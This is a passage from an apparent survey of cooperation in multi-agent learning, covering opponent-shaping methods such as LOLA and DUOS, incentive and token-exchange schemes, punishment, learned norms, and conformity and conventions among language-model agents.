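A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise the return it will have after the co-player's next learning step, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. It takes the co-player to be a naive learner with step size $\beta$, so

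$$\Delta\theta_2 = \beta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

This step depends on $\theta_1$, which means that agent 1 can influence it. Approximating $V_1$ for a small step and differentiating through $\Delta\theta_2$ gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \alpha\beta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

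In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how agent 1's return would change if agent 2's policy changed. The matrix of second derivatives measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that raises agent 1's return. For instance, if agent 1 retaliates, defection gives agent 2 a lower return, so agent 2's next update moves it towards cooperation.

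Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat with an estimated probability of 81 percent, compared with 21 percent for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, they averaged −1.17.

In a further experiment, the researchers paired agents with different learning rules. The table gives the agent's own average payoff:

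| | Co-player is naive | Co-player uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Agent uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice in both columns, so two principals choosing between these learning rules would both pick it for selfish reasons, and their agents would cooperate. With generous rewards, by contrast, each principal does best to leave its own agent selfish. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumes its co-player is also a LOLA learner, did worse against a LOLA agent than plain LOLA did. But this comparison covers only three gradient-based rules, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether an adversary with a broader search method could exploit LOLA.

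LOLA also requires the agent to know its co-player's parameters, payoffs, learning rule and step size, and a rival's principal has little reason to disclose any of them. The second derivatives it uses are hard to estimate from samples, and the experiments ran 4,000 games in parallel for each update.

An agent can fit a model of its co-player to the moves it observes, but this loses much of the benefit of having access to the co-player's actual parameters. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 percent of the time, and those with fitted models did so about 60 percent of the time.

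### What later methods changed

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false whenever both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. LOLA's extra term can also push agents away from stable points where naive learners would settle. As a fix, the paper proposes training a neural network to represent both agents' updates and make them consistent with each other.

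An agent can also look further ahead by simulating several of its co-player's learning steps. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), LOLA agents cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they simulate few steps, but when they simulate many, each tries to extort the other and both do badly.

In the technical sense that William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced in 2012, an extortioner makes cooperation its co-player's best reply but keeps most of the gain. For the example payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the co-player exploited it, 7/26 after it exploited the co-player, and never after mutual defection. Against this strategy, a co-player that always cooperates earns 1.91 per round while the extortioner earns 3.73, and a co-player that always defects ends up with 1. A learner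 that follows its own payoff will therefore move towards full cooperation, though it will earn much less than the extortioner. When two such extortioners meet, they end up in mutual defection and get 1 each, so either would gain by giving way.

Other methods avoid differentiating through the co-player's update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats a long series of matches as a single game in which each move is to choose a policy for the next match. The agent learns by trial and error which policies lead its co-player to learn behavior that benefits the agent. In matrix games, though, M-FOS still observes both players' policies.

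Advantage Alignment changes the quantity that an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm learns from. An agent's advantage, $A$, measures how much better an outcome was for it than it expected. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the modified advantage for agent $i$ at time $t$, with $\lambda$ here for the weight on the shaping term:

$$A^{*}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \lambda\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_{i,k}\right) A_{j,t}$$

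The inner sum is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for agent $i$. A benefit to agent $j$ then counts in favour of an action, whereas harm to $j$ counts in its favour if things have gone worse than expected. The formula builds in something close to reciprocity, and it applies to more than two agents. However, Lee's team could not reproduce the method's published results and left it out of their comparison.

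Lee and colleagues' method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), does not need access to the co-player's internal workings. After each match of 20 rounds, a network takes the agent's record of the match and its own payoffs, and outputs a change to the agent's policy. They trained this network to maximise the agent's return over a lifetime of many matches. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 percent. When DUOS instead used its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, which shows that DUOS had steered the learner by changing its policy over time.

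Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8 percent of their final rounds. The shared reward used in training partly explains this. DUOS played against itself in 40 percent of the initial training, and each copy's score was then the average of the two copies' returns. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule almost the same as ordinary learning. Lee and colleagues leave Cleanup and Harvest to future work.

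### Training against a varied population

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google propose a simpler route to cooperation. They argue that agents trained against a wide enough variety of co-players need no special machinery for shaping them.

Their agents are sequence models, which read the whole history of the current game before each move. They can change their play in response to what they have seen without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. The threshold is again 0.5.

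Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. The fixed opponents used the same five-probability format as Foerster's agents, with each probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent didn't know which kind of opponent it had and had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

The team tried two learning algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that the agents used as independent learners. The other was a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent has a network that predicts the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, it uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimates the value $\hat{Q}$ of each action $a$. It then adjusts the network's own prediction $p$ of what it would do after history $x$:

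$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x, a)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the estimates count. The team first trained the network on 200,000 games between random fixed players. In each of 30 phases, they then collected 20,000 games with the improved policy and retrained the network from scratch on all the games so far.

Over ten random seeds, agents trained with either algorithm converged to cooperation with other learning agents. Two controls ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they trained against the full mixture, but the researchers told them at the start of each game whether they faced a learner and, if not, which fixed policy, so they didn't need to infer this from their opponent's behaviour.

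To find out why the mixture produced cooperation, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against fixed opponents. The agent learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best reply, so within a single game it behaved much like a naive learner.

They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by getting it to adapt towards cooperation and then taking the larger share. The extortioner earned about 1.25 per round with A2C, more than the 1 available from mutual cooperation, and about 0.9 with PPI. The difference could mean that the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or that A2C found a better way to exploit its target.

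Finally, two extortioners trained against each other. Each could still adapt during a game, so each pushed the other to cooperate more before the game ended. The weight updates between games then reinforced that shift, and the PPI agents settled on cooperation. In the mixed population, every learner both adapts within a game, which leaves it open to extortion, and learns across games to extort others.

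Two A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but on some seeds they later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. This did not happen in the full mixture, so the fixed opponents may help to maintain cooperation as well as start it.

The controls show that the agents needed both varied opponents and uncertainty about whom they faced. They don't by themselves establish that extortion caused the cooperation. A simpler explanation would be that an agent unsure of its opponent has to use one policy for everybody, and that some of the fixed opponents reward conditional cooperation. The experiment with two extortioners supports the researchers' account, but it started from policies they had trained to extort.

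Weis and colleagues suggest that the result may also hold for foundation models, the large models behind today's language-model agents, since these also learn in context and train on varied data. The experiment, however, used networks with only 128 hidden units, which played one two-player game with perfect observation. Each game also had a fixed length of 100 rounds. The team considers this long enough to approximate an endless game for networks this small, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end.

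### When learning settles on cooperation

Experiments like these show where particular agents ended up. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which cooperation is stable for ordinary reinforcement learners. It uses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates gives up $c$ to give its co-player a larger benefit $b$. The criterion is that the action a strategy prescribes must bring a strictly higher long-run return than any alternative in every situation the agent can observe. Learners that start close enough to such a strategy return to it.

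Two cooperative strategies that remember one round pass the test. Permanent retaliation requires $\delta > c/b$, which is the earlier threshold rewritten for this game. Win-stay, lose-shift requires $\delta > c/(b-c)$. With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25.

Permanent retaliation becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely explore, probably because a patient agent stuck in mutual defection gains by cooperating now and then, in case its partner happens to try cooperation in the same round. Win-stay, lose-shift remains stable. In simulations with $\delta = 0.999$, learners that initially preferred defection switched to win-stay, lose-shift.

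Tit-for-tat fails the test at every $\delta$. When $\delta$ exceeds $c/b$, a learner with a tit-for-tat partner does better by cooperating even after a defection, because this ends the cycle of retaliation. The learner therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally, and its partner can then learn to exploit it. LOLA agents do learn tit-for-tat, but they have an extra reason to retaliate because their update accounts for how retaliation affects what the partner learns.

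These results depend heavily on the payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift would need $\delta$ above 1 in the example game and with the payoffs that Foerster's and Weis's teams used. The donation game in the simulations had a benefit five times the cost, so even one round without cooperation is a large loss.

Constant defection also remains stable in the repeated donation game, so something had to move the simulated learners out of it. Geng and colleagues attribute their escape to chance. Agents update from a limited batch of $B$ interactions, which introduces noise that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$. In a Stag Hunt, agents escaped defection faster when batches were smaller. Noise can also push agents out of cooperation, so they spend more time cooperating than defecting only if they leave defection more readily than they leave cooperation.

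Too little exploration can also lead agents to cooperate when each would earn more by defecting, as in a one-shot donation game. In this game, two learners that start with identical and sufficiently optimistic estimates can keep cooperating most of the time if their exploration rate is below $1 - \sqrt{c/b}$, or about 0.29 when $b$ is twice $c$. They update their estimate for defection too rarely to discover that it is better, and the cooperation disappears when they explore more.

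In other settings, exploration helps. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection sends the world into a degraded state where nobody earns anything. The world recovers with a probability of 5 percent per round. Their agents receive a bonus, with weight $\eta$, for keeping their choices varied. If $z$ is the logarithm of an agent's probability of cooperating divided by its probability of defecting, and $D$ is the difference in long-run value between the two actions, then learning follows

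$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z$$

The term $-\eta z$ steadily weakens any preference the agent has, so a strong preference lasts only if the values continue to support it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\eta = 0.5$, only about half of starting policies led to cooperation, and agents that began with a strong preference for defection kept it. At $\eta = 1.5$, every starting policy led to cooperation. At $\eta = 3$ and $\eta = 5.5$, exploration weakened the preference for cooperation as well.

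In both analyses, cooperation is stable only if agents value the future enough. In Gathering, where attacking a rival brought rewards later, patience made agents less cooperative. Patience favours cooperation only when defecting harms the defector later.

In the game with the degraded state, those consequences come from the environment rather than a co-player's response, so the result is more about exploration than reciprocity. Geng and colleagues also caution that their agents explore by varying single actions. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation requires a coordinated series of actions, and more randomness at each step may disrupt it. For example, an agent that moves at random in Cleanup will rarely reach the river and clean it.

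## Rewards, punishments and norms between agents

Retaliation works well between two players because it hurts only the one that defected. In a larger group, an agent that stops contributing in response to a free-rider also hurts everyone who did contribute. Agents that can reward or fine one another individually don't have this problem, since they can target only the free-rider.

### Learning to pay a co-player

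*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which each agent learns an incentive function alongside its policy. The function takes the agent's own observation and the actions all the other agents just took, and outputs a reward for each of them. These rewards range from zero to a maximum of 2 or 3, depending on the game, so the function can reward but not penalize. Each recipient learns from its environmental reward plus the rewards it receives from other agents.

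Ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle with a simpler design in which rewarding a co-player is just one more action. It evaluates an action by the rewards that follow in the same episode, but rewarding a co-player changes that agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from the reward, often over many episodes. Until then, the giver loses reward and gets nothing in return.

LIO gets around this by training the incentive function through the recipient's learning. If agent 1 pays agent 2, one cycle of training goes as follows:

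1. The agents play an episode, and agent 1 makes payments using an incentive function with parameters $\eta$.
2. Agent 2 updates its policy parameters from $\theta_2$ to $\hat\theta_2$, counting the payments as reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Agent 1 changes $\eta$ to increase its own environmental return in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

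The direction of that last change is

$$\left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta_2}{\partial \eta}\right)^{T} \nabla_{\hat\theta_2} V_1 \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla_{\eta} L$$

where $V_1$ is agent 1's environmental return, $L$ is the total it paid and $\alpha$ is the weight on that cost. The first factor measures how the payments change what agent 2 learns, and the second measures how that change affects agent 1. LOLA also differentiates through a co-player's learning, but a LOLA agent can influence its co-player only by changing its own behaviour. A LIO agent can use payments and leave its policy alone.

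Yang and colleagues tested LIO in Escape Room, a small game. In the two-player version, one player can gain 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9, because the agent that left learned to reward the one at the lever. Ordinary learners with an added action for giving rewards sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

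In two-agent games of Cleanup on small maps, one LIO agent did the cleaning while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents and nearly as much as agents trained on a joint reward. For much of training, the picker gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for cleaning shots that missed the waste. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing and it had no more misses to learn from.

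Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Foerster's team used (−1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator if only one defects). But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. Whatever the LIO agent does, its partner gets 1 less per round by cooperating than by defecting, so a reward slightly above 1 is enough to make cooperating the better choice. The partner would then end up with slightly more than −2 per round, barely better than mutual defection.

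When the LIO agent exploits its partner, it gets 0 from the game, the best payoff available. If it also had to give the partner 1 from its own reward, it would be left with −1, the same as from mutual cooperation. But LIO counts the rewards an agent gives away only when training the incentive function, and does not subtract them from the reward that the policy learns from. The policy therefore learns from a higher reward for exploiting a partner than it would if they were subtracted.

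Agents in LIO also can't refuse a reward from another agent, and the agent giving it needs to see what all the others do. In a version where agents can't directly access each other's parameters, each agent fits a model of the others, which requires their observations and rewards. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using incentives to exploit others.

### Gifts and acknowledgment tokens

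The simpler design, which makes payment an ordinary action, has had odd effects in Harvest. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents a beam that splits a reward of 1 among everyone in range. They compared three ways of funding these gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses 1 reward whenever it gives. The other two rules let agents give without reducing their own reward, from a separate budget of either 40 gifts per episode or one gift for every two apples collected.

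Only the zero-sum groups avoided the collapse of the apple stock, which lasted from about episode 1500 to 3500 in the other groups. Generosity explains little of this difference. Agents act at random early in training, so they sometimes give by accident, and under the zero-sum rule an accidental gift lowers their own reward if another agent is in range. Lupu and Precup think that agents therefore learned early to knock others out of the game with the tagging beam. By the time apples ran short, they were accurate enough with the beam to keep the number of harvesters down.

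The gifts may also have helped a little. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams and tested the agents again, those from zero-sum groups harvested more sustainably for part of training, sometimes leaving isolated apples unpicked. But agents in every group eventually stopped giving. Gifting had become another social dilemma, because each agent did better by keeping its own reward while others gave.

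Gifting promotes cooperation more easily when cooperation is already an equilibrium and agents avoid it only because it is risky, as in Stag Hunt. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) found that gifting made selfish learners more likely to reach the better equilibrium in high-risk games of this kind. Agents don't need to keep giving once they reach that equilibrium.

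*Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which agents follow a fixed protocol instead of choosing whether to give. An agent first checks whether it is doing at least as well as it expected. If so, it sends its neighbours a token worth $x$ as a kind of thanks. Each neighbour adds the token to its own situation and replies with $+x$ if the result is at least as good as it expected, or $-x$ if not. The largest token and the lowest reply an agent receives are both added to its reward, so one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to impose a penalty.

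In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators thank each other and accept each other's thanks, so each gains $2x$. A defector thanks the agent it exploited, which gains $x$ from the token but replies with a penalty of $x$. With the payoffs from the first section (5, 3, 1 and 0) and $x = 1$, the table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

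Cooperating is now better against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. In general, $x$ must be at least $P - S$ and at least $(T - R)/3$.

With $x = 1$, MATE agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in the Coin Game they left each other's coins alone more often than agents using LIO or gifting. In Harvest with twelve agents, the other methods improved and then slowly declined as agents tagged each other more, while MATE held steady. When Phan and colleagues let one agent leave the protocol, cooperation fell among four agents in the Coin Game, but the change made no difference in Harvest.

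The extra $2x$ for mutual cooperation is not taken from any agent and exists only in the rewards that the agents learn from. MATE is therefore closer to the altered rewards of the second section than to a payment between two parties, although the change now depends on what other agents report.

### Incentives that survive a change of scale

Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by ten leaves the dilemma unchanged, but a token worth 1 no longer solves it. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 49 after the penalty, while mutual cooperation earns 32. The token would have to be worth at least 10. *MEDIATE* (2024) calls the preset token value a central limitation of MATE and tries to remove that limitation.

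*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no preset incentive value, called Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE). An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours the reward it just received. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The first agent then adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it computed.

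Suppose one agent keeps defecting on a cooperator. The defector reports $T$, and its partner, which has been averaging $S$, replies with $S - T$. Their rewards become

$$T + (S - T) = S \qquad\text{and}\qquad S - (S - T) = T$$

so the two agents have swapped payoffs. In the example game, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator 5. An agent now gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator against 0 for defecting, and 5 for cooperating with a defector against 1 for defecting. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten, or adding 100 to each, leaves these comparisons the same. When both agents make the same move repeatedly, the difference is zero and nothing changes.

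Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and with four agents, and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times. With fixed rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four different ways:

| Change in rewards over 4,000 epochs | Effect on DRIVE |
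|---|---|
| Steady rise to five times the original | No significant change |
| Decay to about 2 percent of the original | No significant change |
| Rise in steps, from ten times the original to about fourteen | No significant change |
| Swings that at times bring rewards close to zero | Short dips, then recovery |

Agents using MATE maintained their cooperation only under the steady rise in Harvest. In every other case they cooperated much less, sometimes less than ordinary learners. LIO maintained its performance in the four-agent Coin Game but did much worse in the other games, even though it learns how much reward to give other agents.

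DRIVE depends on truthful reports, as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge. A false reply can impose an unjustified penalty on an honest agent. They argue that an agent that withholds its reports gains no stable advantage because it loses the benefits of the exchange. This seems doubtful in the two-player game, where a defector that stays out of the exchange keeps its payoff of 5 and loses no bonus, since mutual cooperation carries none. DRIVE also works only if each principal lets the exchange change what its agent learns from, and a selfish principal has the same reason to refuse this as it had to refuse a generous reward. Principals could instead agree on payments in a binding contract, but they would have to negotiate it first.

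### What it costs to punish

Fines don't need the target's consent, but somebody has to pay for them. In the public goods game from the first section, four players have 20 tokens each, and a player gains 12 by withholding all 20. In the usual version with punishment, players see what everyone contributed and can then assign fine points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Four points cancel the free-rider's gain of 12, so five make free-riding a loss.

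If three players contribute everything and one of them fines the free-rider five points, the payoffs for the round are:

| | Before the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 44 | 29 |
| Contributor who punishes | 24 | 19 |
| Each of the other two contributors | 24 | 24 |

The free-rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so the fine works as a deterrent. But the punisher now has the lowest payoff in the group.

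Whether the fine is worth paying for depends on how the free-rider responds. If the free-rider contributes 20 tokens in the following round, each of the other players gains 8. A selfish player who values next round's payoff at more than 5/8 of this round's would therefore pay for the fine if nobody else would. However, the other two contributors gain the same 8 without paying. Each of the three would rather leave the punishment to another, and if all of them wait, the free-rider goes unpunished. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Fining those who fail to punish raises the same problem again, because somebody has to pay for those fines too.

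The problem is worse when players know which round is the last, because a fine in that round can't bring any future benefit. No selfish player would pay to impose one, so a free-rider who understands this has no reason to fear being fined. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, working backwards from the last, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Punishment also reduces the group's total. The fine in the table destroys 20 tokens (5 from the punisher and 15 from the target), while 20 extra tokens in the common project add only 12 to the group's total. The free-rider has to contribute fully for two rounds before the group recovers the loss. A threat destroys no tokens if nobody has to carry it out, so punishment works best once free-riding has become rare.

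People often punish free-riders even when they have little to gain from it. Fehr and Gächter's subjects paid to fine free-riders even when groups changed every round, so that a punisher could hardly benefit from the target's later contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites figures from earlier experiments in which human contributions in the final round were about 3 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

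Teo ran the same game with language-model agents, using six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At every size, final-round contributions were lower when agents could punish, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, contributed 15.56 tokens without punishment and 13.59 with it.

Part of the trouble was that the agents often fined the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more fines. Some people do this too, and researchers usually explain it as free-riders taking revenge on those who fined them. Teo found no sign of revenge among the models, since the fines an agent received barely predicted the fines it gave in the next round. The largest model did fine low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly, from 8.01 to 7.50.

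A fine also deters only an agent that changes its behaviour in response. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while those of Teo's agents mostly stayed flat or rose. He concludes that the agents chose a level of cooperation to suit the general type of game and kept to it. If so, fines could do little to change their contributions. The agents also started out contributing more than people did, which left less room for improvement.

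This is thin evidence about language models in general, because it comes from a single-author working draft that tested one family of fairly small models. The study's program also recorded a fine of zero whenever it could not read a model's answer, so the agents probably punished more than the data show. Who got fined changed with model size and the wording of the prompt. Larger models may well punish more sensibly, but adding fines to a group of language-model agents may not work as it does with people.

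### Learning what the group punishes

Fines are more predictable when agents agree on what deserves one. A norm is a shared rule of conduct. If an agent breaks one, others disapprove or punish it, for example by fining it or refusing to deal with it. A designer could write norms in advance, but agents can also learn them by watching who gets punished.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for agents to learn a group's norms from its sanctions. Each agent can see every sanction in the group, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. It uses the sanctions to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of what another agent is doing in a given situation. The agent then receives an extra reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier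 labels as disapproved, and a penalty for punishing behaviour labelled as approved.

This design gets around the second-order problem by changing the agents' rewards so that they are willing to punish others even at a loss to themselves. It doesn't specify which behaviour to punish. If agents happen to punish one kind of behaviour slightly more often at first, their classifiers learn the pattern and they punish that behaviour more consistently, which gives other agents a reason to avoid it.

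In one of the test worlds, berries of several colours grow better when one colour dominates the field. The group gains by settling on a colour, but agents prefer different colours, and any agent can leave the replanting to others. Norms emerged among agents with the classifier, and under some conditions they helped the group overcome these problems. But the classifier learns only what the group punishes, whether or not the punishment helps, so a group could enforce a harmful rule just as consistently.

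The method also needs sanctions to be public. Phan and colleagues object to this requirement because global communication is often resource-intensive or impossible. Their MATE agents exchange tokens only with their neighbours.

Agents need practice to learn to enforce a rule, and they can get it from enforcing an arbitrary one. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed learning agents in a world with several kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting their losses to the berry that caused them. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo received a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing the marked agent.

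Agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it, because punishment followed the act much sooner than illness did. Envy and guilt helped in Cleanup and Harvest for much the same reason. Adding a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry, deprived agents of some good food but raised their overall returns.

It did so because it produced more rule-breakers to punish. Agents had more chances to learn what the mark meant and how to catch a marked agent, so they became reliable enforcers sooner. Compliance came after enforcement, since an agent has no reason to obey a rule until others reliably punish those who break it. Earlier enforcement therefore led agents to learn to avoid the poisonous berry earlier too.

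The result explains how agents might learn to enforce a rule, but not who would enforce it if punishing others left them worse off. Köster and colleagues rewarded agents for punishing a rule-breaker, whereas in the public goods game the punisher gives up a token for each point of punishment. They also chose both rules themselves. A silly rule helps only if the group also has a useful rule to enforce, and only while the extra practice at enforcement is worth more than the food the silly rule forbids.

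### Settling on a convention

Some shared rules need no enforcement. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right gains nothing and may crash. Driving on the left is a convention, a shared choice among equally good options that each agent follows because the others do. A rule against free-riding needs enforcement, because an agent that breaks it gains unless somebody responds.

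Language-model agents can settle on conventions without a leader. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a name from a shared list. Both gained if the names matched and lost if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent games and did not know it was part of a larger population. Groups of 24 to 200 agents still converged on a single name.

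Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when agents tested alone showed no preference among them. This bias arose only from the agents' interaction, so testing them individually would have missed it. Adding a large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention.

Those agents scored points for matching. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested agents without that incentive. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, one agent sees everyone else's current opinion and chooses again. According to ScienceAlert, which reported on the study after its publication in *Science Advances*, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

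Most models followed it anyway. Let $m$ be the difference between the shares of agents that hold the two opinions, so that a 60–40 split gives $m = 0.2$. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is roughly

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. This curve fitted nine of the ten models in their preprint, all but GPT-3.5 Turbo. At $\beta = 0$, agents choose at random. With a 60–40 split and $\beta = 2$, an agent picks the majority opinion with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow. At $\beta = 0.5$ the probability is 0.55, which is less than the majority's current share, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is $\beta = 1$, and the same formula describes how atoms align in a magnet.

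Full agreement requires a stronger force than that. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$ of switching when it next chooses. With $N$ agents, the expected number of dissenters is about $Ne^{-2\beta}$, which drops below one only if $\beta$ exceeds $(\ln N)/2$. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

The threshold rises with group size while the majority force of most models eventually falls, so at some size the two cross. Beyond that point, the time a group needs to reach agreement grows exponentially with its size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated these limits:

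| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

When 150 Llama agents failed to agree and the researchers split them by opinion, the resulting groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together. Informal human groups reach about 150 to 300 people. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge could agree in larger groups, so current models probably have higher limits than these older ones, though the study didn't test them.

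It is unclear why the majority force weakens in large groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to perception, on the grounds that agents recognise a strong majority at any group size but have more trouble noticing a weak one as the list of opinions gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had connected the effect to the social setting of the prompt, because they found no major drop in performance when they gave models simple counting tasks of different lengths. However, a model might count correctly when asked to but not when asked only for its opinion.

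The experiment does not yet show cooperation, because an agent that switches from one meaningless option to another gives nothing up and could not have gained by refusing. It therefore lacks the temptation to defect that defines a social dilemma. De Marzo himself told ScienceAlert that the study had found only a precondition for teamwork and had not shown that agents can yet handle complex tasks as a group.

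If most agents already cooperate, conformity could help in a social dilemma, for instance by settling whose turn it is to clean the river. It can equally keep a group defecting. In a public goods group where three of the four players free-ride, an agent that copies the majority will free-ride too. De Marzo also described newer work in which populations of individually well-behaved agents reached bad collective states by conforming. Removing the cause of the shift was not enough to reverse it.

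## Reputation and gossip

In a large population, two agents may deal with each other only once. Tit-for-tat is then useless, because an agent that was let down gets no chance to respond. But other agents can respond in its place if they hear what happened. In this arrangement, called indirect reciprocity, one agent helps another, and a third that heard about it later helps the first. An agent that refuses to help gets a bad reputation and loses help from agents it has never met. Withholding help also uses fewer of the punisher's resources than imposing a fine, because an agent that turns away a defector keeps what it would have used to help.

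### What a good record is worth

Take a one-way version of the donation game, where only the donor chooses whether to pay $c$ so that the recipient gets $b$. Suppose each agent alternates between the two roles, always with new partners, and everyone else helps any recipient not known to have refused. Let $q$ be the chance that a donor knows its recipient's record. An agent that refuses saves $c$ now. On its next turn as recipient, the donor knows about the refusal with probability $q$, and the agent then misses out on $b$. Helping is the better choice when

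$$qb > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, always helping is better than never helping only if donors know the record with probability $q$ above 1/3. Over two turns, an agent that always helps loses 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. An agent that never helps receives 3 with probability $1 - q$, which averages 2.4 if $q = 0.2$ but 1.5 if $q = 0.5$. If agents discount the next turn by $\delta$, the condition becomes $\delta q > c/b$, so at $\delta = 0.9$, $q$ must exceed 0.37.

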